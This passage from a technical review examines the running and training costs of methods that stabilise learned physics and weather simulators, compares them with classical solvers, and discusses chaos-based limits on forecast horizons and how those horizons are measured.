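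More memory does not reliably reduce drift. When Valevski and colleagues increased GameNGen's history from 4 frames to 64, its predictions hardly improved, and they suspect that longer histories need a different design or training method. A long memory can also preserve errors. Wang and colleagues tested the independently trained model with different caches on 16 prompts. With a cache of about 5 seconds, its drift was 11.07. Keeping every frame raised this to 16.34, while permanently reserving half the cache for the opening frames lowered it to 5.29. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because a complete cache fills up with degraded frames, while the opening frames are still clean. In an interactive world, though, the opening frames don't show what the player has changed since.

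Wang and colleagues also applied their correction at reduced strength to two interactive models, HY-WorldPlay and the driving simulator OmniDreams, and drift fell in both. This correction can keep a street looking real, but it can't recover a parked car that is no longer in the model's memory.

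## What does each remedy cost in training and in use?

Speed is the main reason to build a learned simulator, so a remedy that slows each step gives some of that advantage back. Three numbers determine the running cost of any method:

cost per simulated second = network calls per step × time per call ÷ step length

Lippe and colleagues timed their models of Kolmogorov flow on 16 trajectories of 20 simulated seconds, using one A100 graphics processor. The U-Net took 4.04 seconds. Each of its steps covers about 0.112 simulated seconds, so it needed 178 calls of 23 milliseconds each. PDE-Refiner with three passes calls its network four times per step and took 16.53 seconds.

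### Running costs

The table applies the rule to each family, assuming that every network call takes equally long.

| Method | Network calls per step | Cost relative to a plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection, unrolled training, Jacobian penalties | 1 | 1 |
| Time step m times as long | 1 | 1/m |
| Temporal bundling of M steps | 1/M | Slightly above 1/M |
| Refiner with K passes | K + 1 | K + 1 |
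| Full diffusion sampler | 20 to 200 | 20 to 200 |
| Diffusion correction that rarely acts | About 2 | About 2 |

Additional refinement passes soon improve accuracy too little to justify the extra computation. On the KS equation, going from three passes to eight raises the number of calls per step from four to nine, but keeps the rollout accurate for less than a second longer.

The Thermalizer corrects rollouts with a diffusion network that has to check every new state, which adds a second network call to each step. The denoising itself adds only 1.4% of a call per step on average, since one rollout of 10,000 steps needed only about 140 denoising steps. Liu and colleagues put the compute for SNS and the Thermalizer at about two orders of magnitude below that of ACDM with 200 denoising steps, which fits a ratio of 200 calls to 2. Compared with the 20 to 100 passes that Kohl and colleagues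 used for ACDM, the saving would be only 10-fold to 50-fold.

The best hybrid in the Kolmogorov test took 20.25 seconds, five times as long as the U-Net, and its predictions stayed accurate for slightly less simulated time. One likely reason for the longer runtime is that a conventional solver usually needs short steps to stay stable, whereas each U-Net step covers 16 steps of the original data.

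### Memory and time in training

Remedies that add no computation in use can greatly increase the memory needed for training. To compute a gradient, backpropagation needs the values that each layer produced during the forward pass, called activations. One-step training can discard them after each update. Full backpropagation through K steps works backwards from the last step to the first, so it must keep the activations of all K steps in memory. If the activations for one step take up 4 gigabytes, those for 16 steps take up 64.

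Checkpointing stores only the state at the start of each step and reruns the steps one at a time during the backward pass to recover their activations. Memory falls to about one step's activations plus K stored states, and the gradient stays exact. Rerunning the steps requires a second forward pass, which increases total arithmetic by about a third, since a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

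Cutting the gradient between steps also reduces memory use to that of one step, but it doesn't save time. *Solver-as-Teacher* (Wei, Li and Thuerey, 2026) measured both versions on a network with 33 million parameters, using four examples of two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow per update.

| Steps unrolled | Full backpropagation | Cut gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 ms | 42 ms |
| 5 | 172 ms | 209 ms |
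| 15 | 504 ms | 630 ms |

The cut version is slower partly because it runs a separate backward pass for every step. Over a full training run, the difference between methods is smaller than it looks in the table. For the KS equation in three dimensions, fine-tuning on recorded states took 1.4 to 2.6 hours on one processor, depending on the network, and unrolled training took 2.4 to 5.6 hours.

Wei and colleagues mainly study a form of DAgger that uses a numerical solver as the expert. The network runs for five steps, and the solver continues from each state along the way to supply 15 target states. The solver can do this because it uses the same grid as the network. It took 42 of the 210 milliseconds per update. Compared with unrolled training on recorded targets, the solver's targets lowered the average rollout error on all seven test problems, by between 2.4% and 22.6%. Wei and colleagues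 also tried a larger network as the expert, but it took 709 milliseconds per update, 17 times as long as the solver, and its targets were usually worse.

### Unrolling a diffusion model

Unrolled training is especially compute-intensive for diffusion models because each time step takes many network calls. With a 20-pass sampler, producing one imperfect state to train on takes 20 calls. Full backpropagation would also require memory for the activations from all 20.

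Le Cleï, Thuerey and Zhu (2026), in *Bias-Constrained Diffusion Schedules for PDE Emulations*, replace these 20 calls with one, using a method they call proxy unrolled training. They add noise to the true next state at the lowest level in the schedule and have the model remove it. The denoised state contains some of the model's own errors, and the model trains to predict the following state from it.

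The shortcut is accurate only if the earlier denoising passes would have brought the model to about the same point. They may not, because diffusion models have a version of exposure bias within each time step. In training, every pass starts from a true state plus noise, but in use it starts from the previous pass's estimate plus noise, so errors can build up from pass to pass. A single proxy pass gave nearly the same gradient as the full sampler with one noise schedule that avoided this bias, but with another schedule even four passes did not.

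Le Cleï and colleagues therefore choose the noise levels to keep this bias small:

1. Train a model on many noise levels. At each level, let it denoise a true state, add noise to its estimate and denoise again.
2. If the second error is at most 5% larger than the first, save the model and stop training on that level.
3. Start the schedule at the lowest level that passed. Then repeatedly take the largest jump to a higher level that keeps the error from one pass to the next within the same 5% limit.
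4. Train a new model on the resulting schedule, and fine-tune it with proxy unrolling.

For Kolmogorov flow, the search doubles training from 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) to 2,000, and fine-tuning adds another 200. The next table shows the results for this flow. The last column shows how far the predicted energy spectra are from the true ones at the end of the rollout. Only tenfold differences in that column are meaningful.

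| Method | Squared error, one step (× 10⁻⁷) | Squared error, ten steps (× 10⁻⁵) | Accurate horizon | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, unrolled training | 9.5 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 0.91 |
| Diffusion, linear schedule | 13.0 | 31.6 | 9.7 | 210,000 |
| PDE-Refiner | 11.2 | 8.2 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Diffusion, new schedule | 8.1 | 21.8 | 10.7 | 370,000 |
| New schedule and proxy unrolling | 8.1 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 0.38 |

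The new schedule improved individual steps, but long rollouts still became unphysical. Proxy unrolling fixed that. However, the complete method stayed accurate only 10% longer than the U-Net, and a diffusion model needs several network calls for every one the U-Net makes.

The gains only partly carried over to other flows. On the KS equation, PDE-Refiner stayed accurate for 88.0 seconds and the new method for 86.1. For flow near the speed of sound, a U-Net trained on eight-step rollouts had the lowest final error, although its first-step error was about ten times higher. Le Cleï and colleagues found that proxy unrolling helps most when a model develops sudden artefacts, and little when it drifts steadily.

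### Samplers with fewer passes

Other methods reduce the computation needed to run a diffusion model. The simplest is to run the same model with fewer passes, but this lowers quality. In an example from *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026), cutting the passes from 100 to 20 raised a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 4.16 to 6.84. That test used small photographs, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a fluid simulation would lose.

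Liu and colleagues list several alternatives for physical systems. One skips the last denoising steps by jumping to an estimate of the clean state. Another runs the diffusion in a compressed representation, where each call takes less compute. DYffusion replaces the usual noising and denoising with two networks, one that forecasts a later state and one that interpolates between states.

Distillation trains a new network to reproduce the output of a many-pass model in one or a few calls. *Ultra Fast PDE Solving via Physics Guided Few-step Diffusion* (2026) presents one such method, Phys-Instruct, whose training loss compares the distributions of the two models' outputs and penalises violations of the governing equation. The finished network needs neither the equation nor further correction. A consistency model, which learns to jump from any noise level to a clean state, has a similar aim. Le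 Cleï and colleagues cite the 2025 weather model Swift as an example of using consistency models or distillation to speed up autoregressive diffusion simulators, although Liu and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no such work.

### The comparison with a classical solver

Lippe and colleagues' reference solver took 31 minutes on the Kolmogorov test, 460 times as long as the U-Net. This ratio overstates the U-Net's advantage, because the solver was far more accurate. A user satisfied with the U-Net's accuracy could run the solver faster on a coarser grid.

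McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for comparing a learned solver with a classical one. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal run time, and the classical method must be an efficient one for the problem. They reviewed 76 articles on fluid-related equations that reported beating a standard solver. Of these, 60 broke at least one rule, including the original FNO and MeshGraphNets papers, which compared run times at unequal accuracy. They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The classical solver did better in seven, and the learned method still did better in the other three, one of which used the FNO.

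Lippe and colleagues' other results allow a rough correction for accuracy. On a 1024 by 1024 grid, the same solver had an accurate horizon of 8.8, slightly below the U-Net's 9.7. Halving the resolution leaves a quarter of the cells and typically allows a time step twice as long, so this run should take an eighth as long, about four minutes. The U-Net would then be at least 57 times as fast as an equally accurate solver of this type, and PDE-Refiner at least 14 times. Applying the second rule could reduce these margins further. The solver uses a finite-volume method, which tracks the flow between neighbouring cells. For another learned fluid solver, McGreivy and Hakim replaced a finite-volume baseline with one that computes derivatives by writing the flow as a sum of waves, and the new baseline beat the network.

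Some later studies follow the first rule carefully. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) compares neural operators with well-chosen solvers on three problems, without counting the resources used for data and training. The networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the solvers were faster at high accuracy. For a time-dependent fluid, the network was faster because it took fewer, longer time steps. *DGNet* (2026) also compares its network with a solver at several mesh resolutions and finds that the network has a large advantage at equal accuracy. But that solver solves a nonlinear system of equations iteratively, and a simpler method might be faster.

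Data and training costs can change the result. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, calculate how many simulations a user must run before a network saves time overall:

break-even number = cost of data and training ÷ (cost of an equally accurate solver run − cost of a network run)

For one of the fluids Zhang and colleagues studied, a full-resolution solver run takes 0.0435 seconds. If generating data and training take 1,000 seconds, the network has to replace at least 23,000 runs to break even, even if its own runs take no time. On simple periodic problems, the break-even number was in the hundreds of thousands. On flows around several obstacles, where the solver is far slower, a few thousand runs were typically enough. Longer rollouts also favoured the networks, despite their larger errors, because coarse solvers accumulate errors too and so need a finer grid.

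A finer grid alone doesn't help the network break even. In a test of steady flow through porous material, *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) puts an FNO's break-even number at about 30,000 on a 64 by 64 grid and 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid. The amount of training data limited the FNO's accuracy, so a coarse solver could still match it, while the FNO became slower on the finer grid.

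Wei and colleagues compared their fastest networks with the solvers that supplied their targets. The table gives the time each takes to advance one state on the same processor.

| Flow | Solver | Network |
|---|---|---|
| KS equation, 160 × 160 | 0.2 ms | 7.1 ms |
| Kolmogorov, 160 × 160 | 2.6 ms | 7.1 ms |
| Kolmogorov, 64 × 64 × 64 | 8.6 ms | 8.8 ms |
| Kolmogorov, 96 × 96 × 96 | 44.5 ms | 14.8 ms |
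| Turbulent channel | 23.3 ms | 8.9 ms |

These solvers ran at full accuracy, so coarser versions could be faster still. Even on the largest Kolmogorov flow, the network is only three times as fast as the solver. A refiner that called this network four times per step would take 59 milliseconds, longer than the solver, and a 20-pass diffusion sampler would take almost seven times as long as the solver.

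## What limits the horizon whatever the training method?

In a chaotic system, extending an accurate forecast requires exponentially smaller errors. Missing variables, unfamiliar conditions and thin training data also shorten the horizon, even in systems that aren't chaotic. Noise injection, unrolled training and refinement can bring a model closer to these limits but don't remove them.

### The price of accuracy in a chaotic system

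Suppose a model reproduces the true dynamics so well that its errors grow only at the system's own rate, λ. An error that starts at a relative size ε then reaches a threshold θ after

T = ln(θ/ε)/λ

Cutting the error by a factor r adds ln(r)/λ to the accurate horizon, however long the horizon was before. The table uses λ = 0.0804 per time unit, the exponent List and colleagues measured for the KS equation. Its last column applies their finding that the error of their correction models fell with the cube root of the parameter count. That estimate is rough, and the bottom row extrapolates far beyond what they tested.

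| Error cut by a factor of | Time units gained | Parameters multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 8 |
| 10 | 29 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 57 | 1,000,000 |

Even a perfect network would eventually diverge from the true trajectory, because computers round numbers. Single precision leaves a relative error of about 10⁻⁷, which takes about 200 time units to grow as large as the field. Double precision reduces the initial error to about 10⁻¹⁶, which takes about 460 time units to grow that large.

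By the same formula, PDE-Refiner's gain of 22 seconds on a similar KS system corresponds to a sixfold cut in effective error. Its root-mean-square one-step error fell only by a factor of about 2.2, which would account for about 10 seconds of the gain. The rest probably came from predicting the weak waves better. The factor of six is approximate because the two KS set-ups differ.

Most networks lose accuracy sooner than the formula predicts. In his KS experiments, Duraisamy found that prediction errors grew faster than the Lyapunov rate, typically a few times faster, with every architecture and training configuration he tried. If errors grow at three times the Lyapunov rate, halving them extends the horizon by 2.9 time units instead of 8.6.

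Chaos does not limit the stable horizon, because it only moves a state to a different part of the attractor. Two runs of a perfect solver from slightly different states also separate, but both remain realistic for as long as they run. The climate emulator ACE2 stayed stable for 80 years, far beyond the horizon for accurate prediction. Duraisamy puts the atmosphere's leading exponents at 0.2 to 0.4 per day, so those 80 years cover roughly 6,000 to 12,000 Lyapunov times.

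### Why fine scales make the problem harder

Duraisamy argues that any learned simulator of a chaotic system with energy at many scales stays accurate for only a finite time, however it is trained. Part of his argument is that networks learn fine detail slowly. He trained a small network to reproduce the sum of four sine waves of equal strength, and the wave with wavenumber 15 took 158 times as many training iterations to learn as the wave with wavenumber 1. In theory, training time grows with the square of the wavenumber, so detail ten times finer needs about 100 times as much training. Special input encodings can speed this up when the relevant wavenumbers are known in advance, but in a turbulent flow those wavenumbers keep changing.

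His FNO for the KS equation, which kept far too much energy at the highest wavenumbers, was also wrong in the bands below them. Across three test trajectories, the average error was 0.4 to 1.3 times the true energy for wavenumbers 16 to 47, and 2,500 to 8,400 times the true energy for wavenumbers 48 to 63.

These figures reflect two different problems. The energy in a band fluctuates, so two realistic but unrelated KS states can easily differ by about as much as the energy itself. The errors below wavenumber 48 may therefore only show that the rollout had left the true trajectory. The excess above wavenumber 48 is unphysical, but it may not be what shortens the forecast. On the same KS benchmark, deleting all waves above wavenumber 60 after every step did not extend a U-Net's accurate horizon.

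The number of Lyapunov times a forecast has to cover varies widely between applications. Duraisamy puts it at three to five for a ten-day weather forecast. In a rotating detonation engine, where a combustion wave circles a ring-shaped chamber, the fastest chemistry takes 10 to 100 nanoseconds and a useful simulation covers a few milliseconds, which is at least 10,000 Lyapunov times. Following one trajectory for that long would require a starting error below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰, so a simulation can realistically predict only the engine's statistics.

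### Does the atmosphere have a two-week limit?

If errors grew exponentially at a fixed rate, reducing the starting error would always extend the forecast, so weather forecasts would have no absolute time limit. The classical limit of about two weeks depends on Edward Lorenz's stronger claim, made in 1969, that errors grow faster at smaller scales.

An error in small eddies spreads to eddies twice their size in roughly the time the small ones take to turn over. If the energy spectrum falls as k^(−5/3), where k is the wavenumber, this time shrinks by a factor of 0.63 whenever the size halves. The total time for an error to climb from infinitely small eddies to a large one with turnover time τ is then about

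τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 2.7τ

Even an infinitely small error therefore ruins the prediction of the large scales after a finite time. If the spectrum falls as k^(−3), eddies of all sizes turn over equally fast, and the sum of their turnover times has no limit. Hakim (2025) summarised the theory this way in a lecture at ECMWF, giving a limit of about 14 days for the shallower spectrum, which applies to the smaller weather scales.

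The evidence for this number is weaker than its fame suggests. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from a five-day error-doubling time in an early atmospheric model. Later experiments compared pairs of almost identical runs of detailed physics-based models and found somewhat longer limits, about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

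### Learned weather models lack the butterfly effect

Meteorologists often reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this rapid growth of tiny errors from small scales. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) looked for it in six learned models, including Pangu-Weather, Aurora, GraphCast and GenCast. They started five forecasts per model from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty and measured how fast the winds diverged.

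In a physics-based model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such burst. GraphCast and GenCast showed faster early growth, but it was spread evenly over the map and unrelated to rain. Selz and Craig attribute it to numerical noise. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM also showed fast growth, but it disappeared when they ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. After about two days, growth rates in all the learned models were similar to those in the physics-based model, so the learned models reproduce the slower chaos that matters for today's forecasts.

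The test used a single starting date, but very different architectures all failed in the same way. The same researchers had found equally slow growth in an earlier study of Pangu-Weather, and LMU Munich concluded that such a model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to coarse training data, and argue that the same coarseness makes the forecasts good. They used a system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, whose exact equations they could solve. Networks trained on every variable at the solver's own time step reproduced the rapid error growth. When networks received only the slow variables, at intervals ten times longer, their leading Lyapunov exponent was about an eighth of the true one, but their forecasts of the slow variables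 were about seven times as accurate.

An accurate model of the full state must amplify errors as fast as the true system does. But a model of only the large scales can learn the average effect of the small scales without reproducing their fast error growth.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the published Pangu-Weather networks. Forecasts from the 24-hour network, run by itself, stayed useful for 9.3 days. Those from the one-hour network stayed useful for 2.0 days, and their small errors grew much faster. They present this as evidence for their explanation, but the one-hour network also needs 24 times as many calls to cover the same period, each adding its own error. It also generated more fine-scale variance than the training data contain. Ordinary network errors could account for much of the drop, so the experiment with the exact equations is stronger evidence.

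### The 30-day forecasts

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state gives a good forecast beyond two weeks. They ran a small version of GraphCast, compared its forecast with the actual weather, and used gradients to adjust the starting state until the error fell. They repeated this for 732 starting times in 2020.

After ten days, forecasts from fitted starting states had an average squared error 86% lower than forecasts from the normal starting states, and the smallest improvement in any case was 77%. For 61 starting times, the starting state was fitted to 32 days of weather. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by the common standard, an anomaly correlation (the correlation between predicted and observed departures from the average climate) of at least 0.6.

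They argue that no such starting states should exist if small-scale errors destroy all predictability within two weeks. In their view, small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, and the missing butterfly effect in learned models may not be a defect. They also checked alternative explanations and found that the forecasts had not simply become smoother, and that 12 cases with a different record of past weather gave similar results.

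However, the 27.5 days lie entirely within the 32 days of weather used for the fit. Chaos makes such a fit powerful, because tiny adjustments at the start can steer the whole forecast towards a known outcome. GraphCast's errors double in about a day, and at that rate a change of one part in a billion grows to full size in 30 days. Skill beyond the fitted period is not independent evidence either, because a forecast fitted to match the weather on day 14 is in effect a new forecast from that day and should stay accurate for a while.

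Some of the adjustment corrects GraphCast's own errors rather than errors in the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, so the comparison understates how much of the improvement carries over. Voosen (2025) reported in *30-day forecast?* that outside experts responded cautiously, and the evidence comes only from past weather.

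*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* suggests how to reconcile the findings. Predictability time is roughly the information in the starting state divided by the rate at which chaos destroys it. That rate is lower for slow, planetary patterns, so they could remain predictable for longer, while the two-week limit applies to the full state. But Lorenz argued that small-scale errors reach even the largest patterns in about two weeks, so a longer limit for those patterns still requires the weak connection between scales that Vonich and Hakim propose. A stronger test would fit the starting state only to observations made before the forecast begins. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can find such states in real time.

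### Limits that have nothing to do with chaos

Even when a system isn't chaotic, a small error about its physical conditions can make a forecast inaccurate. Suppose a wave travels 1% faster than the model predicts because the training data included no fluid of that density. After ten wavelengths, the predicted wave is a tenth of a wavelength behind the real one, and the correlation between them has fallen to about 0.8. Reducing the model's error on the densities it was trained on would not fix this.

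New conditions can also change how chaotic a system is. The KS equation becomes more chaotic as the domain gets longer, so a model run on a longer domain than it was trained on encounters both unfamiliar states and a shorter Lyapunov time. List and colleagues trained on seven lengths between about 35 and 65, and their tests included lengths outside this range. In weather forecasting, unfamiliar conditions include extremes stronger than any in the record. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which learned models failed to predict such extremes.

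Missing variables, such as the eddies that a coarse grid leaves out, set a minimum error. If these eddies change the next state unpredictably by 1% of its normal variation, then in a system with the KS exponent that error alone grows as large as the normal variation after 57 time units. Errors from later steps shorten the horizon further. Duraisamy points out that an exact equation for the coarse state would contain a memory of earlier states and a random force. Past inputs can supply some of the memory, and a generative model can supply the randomness, but neither recovers the actual eddies. For forecasts of the large scales, slower error growth can still outweigh this loss, as it did in the experiment with slow and fast variables.

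The amount of training data is less of an obstacle than researchers once expected. An early method of weather forecasting searched the records for a past state like the current one and predicted that the same weather would follow. By one estimate, this method would need 10³⁰ years of records, while today's models train on about 40 years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference partly to coarse data and partly to the networks, which learn a smooth rule for one short time step and can apply patterns from one region to another. However, 40 years of records still contain few examples of the rarest events.

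### Large general simulators over 20 to 60 steps

The error of Walrus, a network with 1.2 billion parameters trained on many kinds of physics, depends heavily on the system it simulates. The table gives the median VRMSE that Sankaran and colleagues report for Walrus on eight systems from *The Well*.

| System | One step | Steps 1–20 | Steps 21–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves over a staircase-shaped surface | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.007 (to step 46) |
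| Sound waves in a maze | 0.0099 | 0.035 | 0.056 |
| Shear flow | 0.0012 | 0.015 | 0.081 |
| Reacting chemicals | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.127 |
| Rayleigh-Bénard convection | 0.0059 | 0.099 | 0.644 |
| Turbulent radiative layer | 0.0831 | 0.339 | 0.865 |
| Active matter | 0.0057 | 0.126 | 1.245 |
| Viscoelastic fluid | 0.0295 | 0.037 | Too short to test |

Rollouts of waves and sound are still accurate after 20 steps, but rollouts of active matter have lost nearly all skill. If the predicted active matter has the right amplitude, its score of 1.245 implies a correlation with the truth of only about 0.2.

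Sankaran and colleagues compared Walrus with Poseidon-L, MPP-AViT-L and DPOT-H. Walrus had the lowest one-step error on all eight systems, but the lowest error over steps 21 to 60 on only four of the seven systems with long enough simulations. After fine-tuning on rollouts, WaveLiT-9.5M had a lower error than all four models on the radiative layer.

Sankaran and colleagues trained a small network, with 10 million parameters, on all eight systems together, and it predicted every system less accurately than their best specialised networks did. It is unclear whether a network the size of Walrus benefits from such a mixture, because developers of large models rarely train the same network on each system separately.

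### Why reported horizons are hard to compare

The choice of threshold can affect the measured horizon as much as the choice of method. Two common thresholds are a relative error of 10% and a correlation of 0.8, which corresponds to an error of about 63% if the amplitude is right. At the KS exponent, switching from the 10% threshold to the correlation threshold adds 23 time units to the horizon, about as much as PDE-Refiner's entire gain.

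The threshold also changes percentage gains. If two models' errors start at 0.001 and 0.0005 and grow at the KS rate, the more accurate model lasts 15% longer by the 10% threshold and 11% longer by the correlation threshold. The gain is 8.6 time units in both cases, so gains are easier to compare in time units or Lyapunov times than in percentages.

In weather forecasting, one experiment can give several horizons, depending on the measure. The correlation of Vonich and Hakim's fitted forecasts fell to 0.6 at 27.5 days, but the forecasts remained statistically distinguishable from ordinary ones until day 33 and had the same error as them at about day 37. Craig instead defines the horizon as the time when the energy of the differences between forecasts reaches half its maximum.

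A rollout's measured horizon cannot exceed the length of the test. If a test stops at 100 steps while many rollouts are still accurate, the average understates the true horizon and hides differences between the best models. The median avoids this as long as fewer than half the rollouts are still accurate at the end.

Converting steps into physical time removes one source of confusion. Duraisamy goes further and recommends reporting horizons in Lyapunov times or the turnover times of large eddies. But Lyapunov times need care too. The value from List and colleagues is an average over seven domain lengths, so it doesn't describe any one of them exactly. Growth rates also depend on how the error is measured. If an error's energy doubles every day, its amplitude doubles every two days.

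Weak baselines can exaggerate gains in accuracy as well as in speed. Sankaran and colleagues compared WaveLiT with an older wavelet-based network of about the same size, which they ran with its default settings. The older network's one-step error on active matter was 0.574, compared with 0.011 for WaveLiT. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't perfectly fair, and the default settings may explain much of the roughly fiftyfold gap. Duraisamy asks for comparisons with optimised solvers and simpler reduced models on equivalent hardware, and for errors to be reported separately by scale.

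Many studies also train too few networks to tell a real gain from chance. Suppose the horizon varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 time units, and a study trains three networks per method. The difference between two methods' mean horizons then has a standard error of about 4 units, so a gain of 8 units could easily be luck. Halving the error on the KS equation extends the horizon by only slightly more than that.
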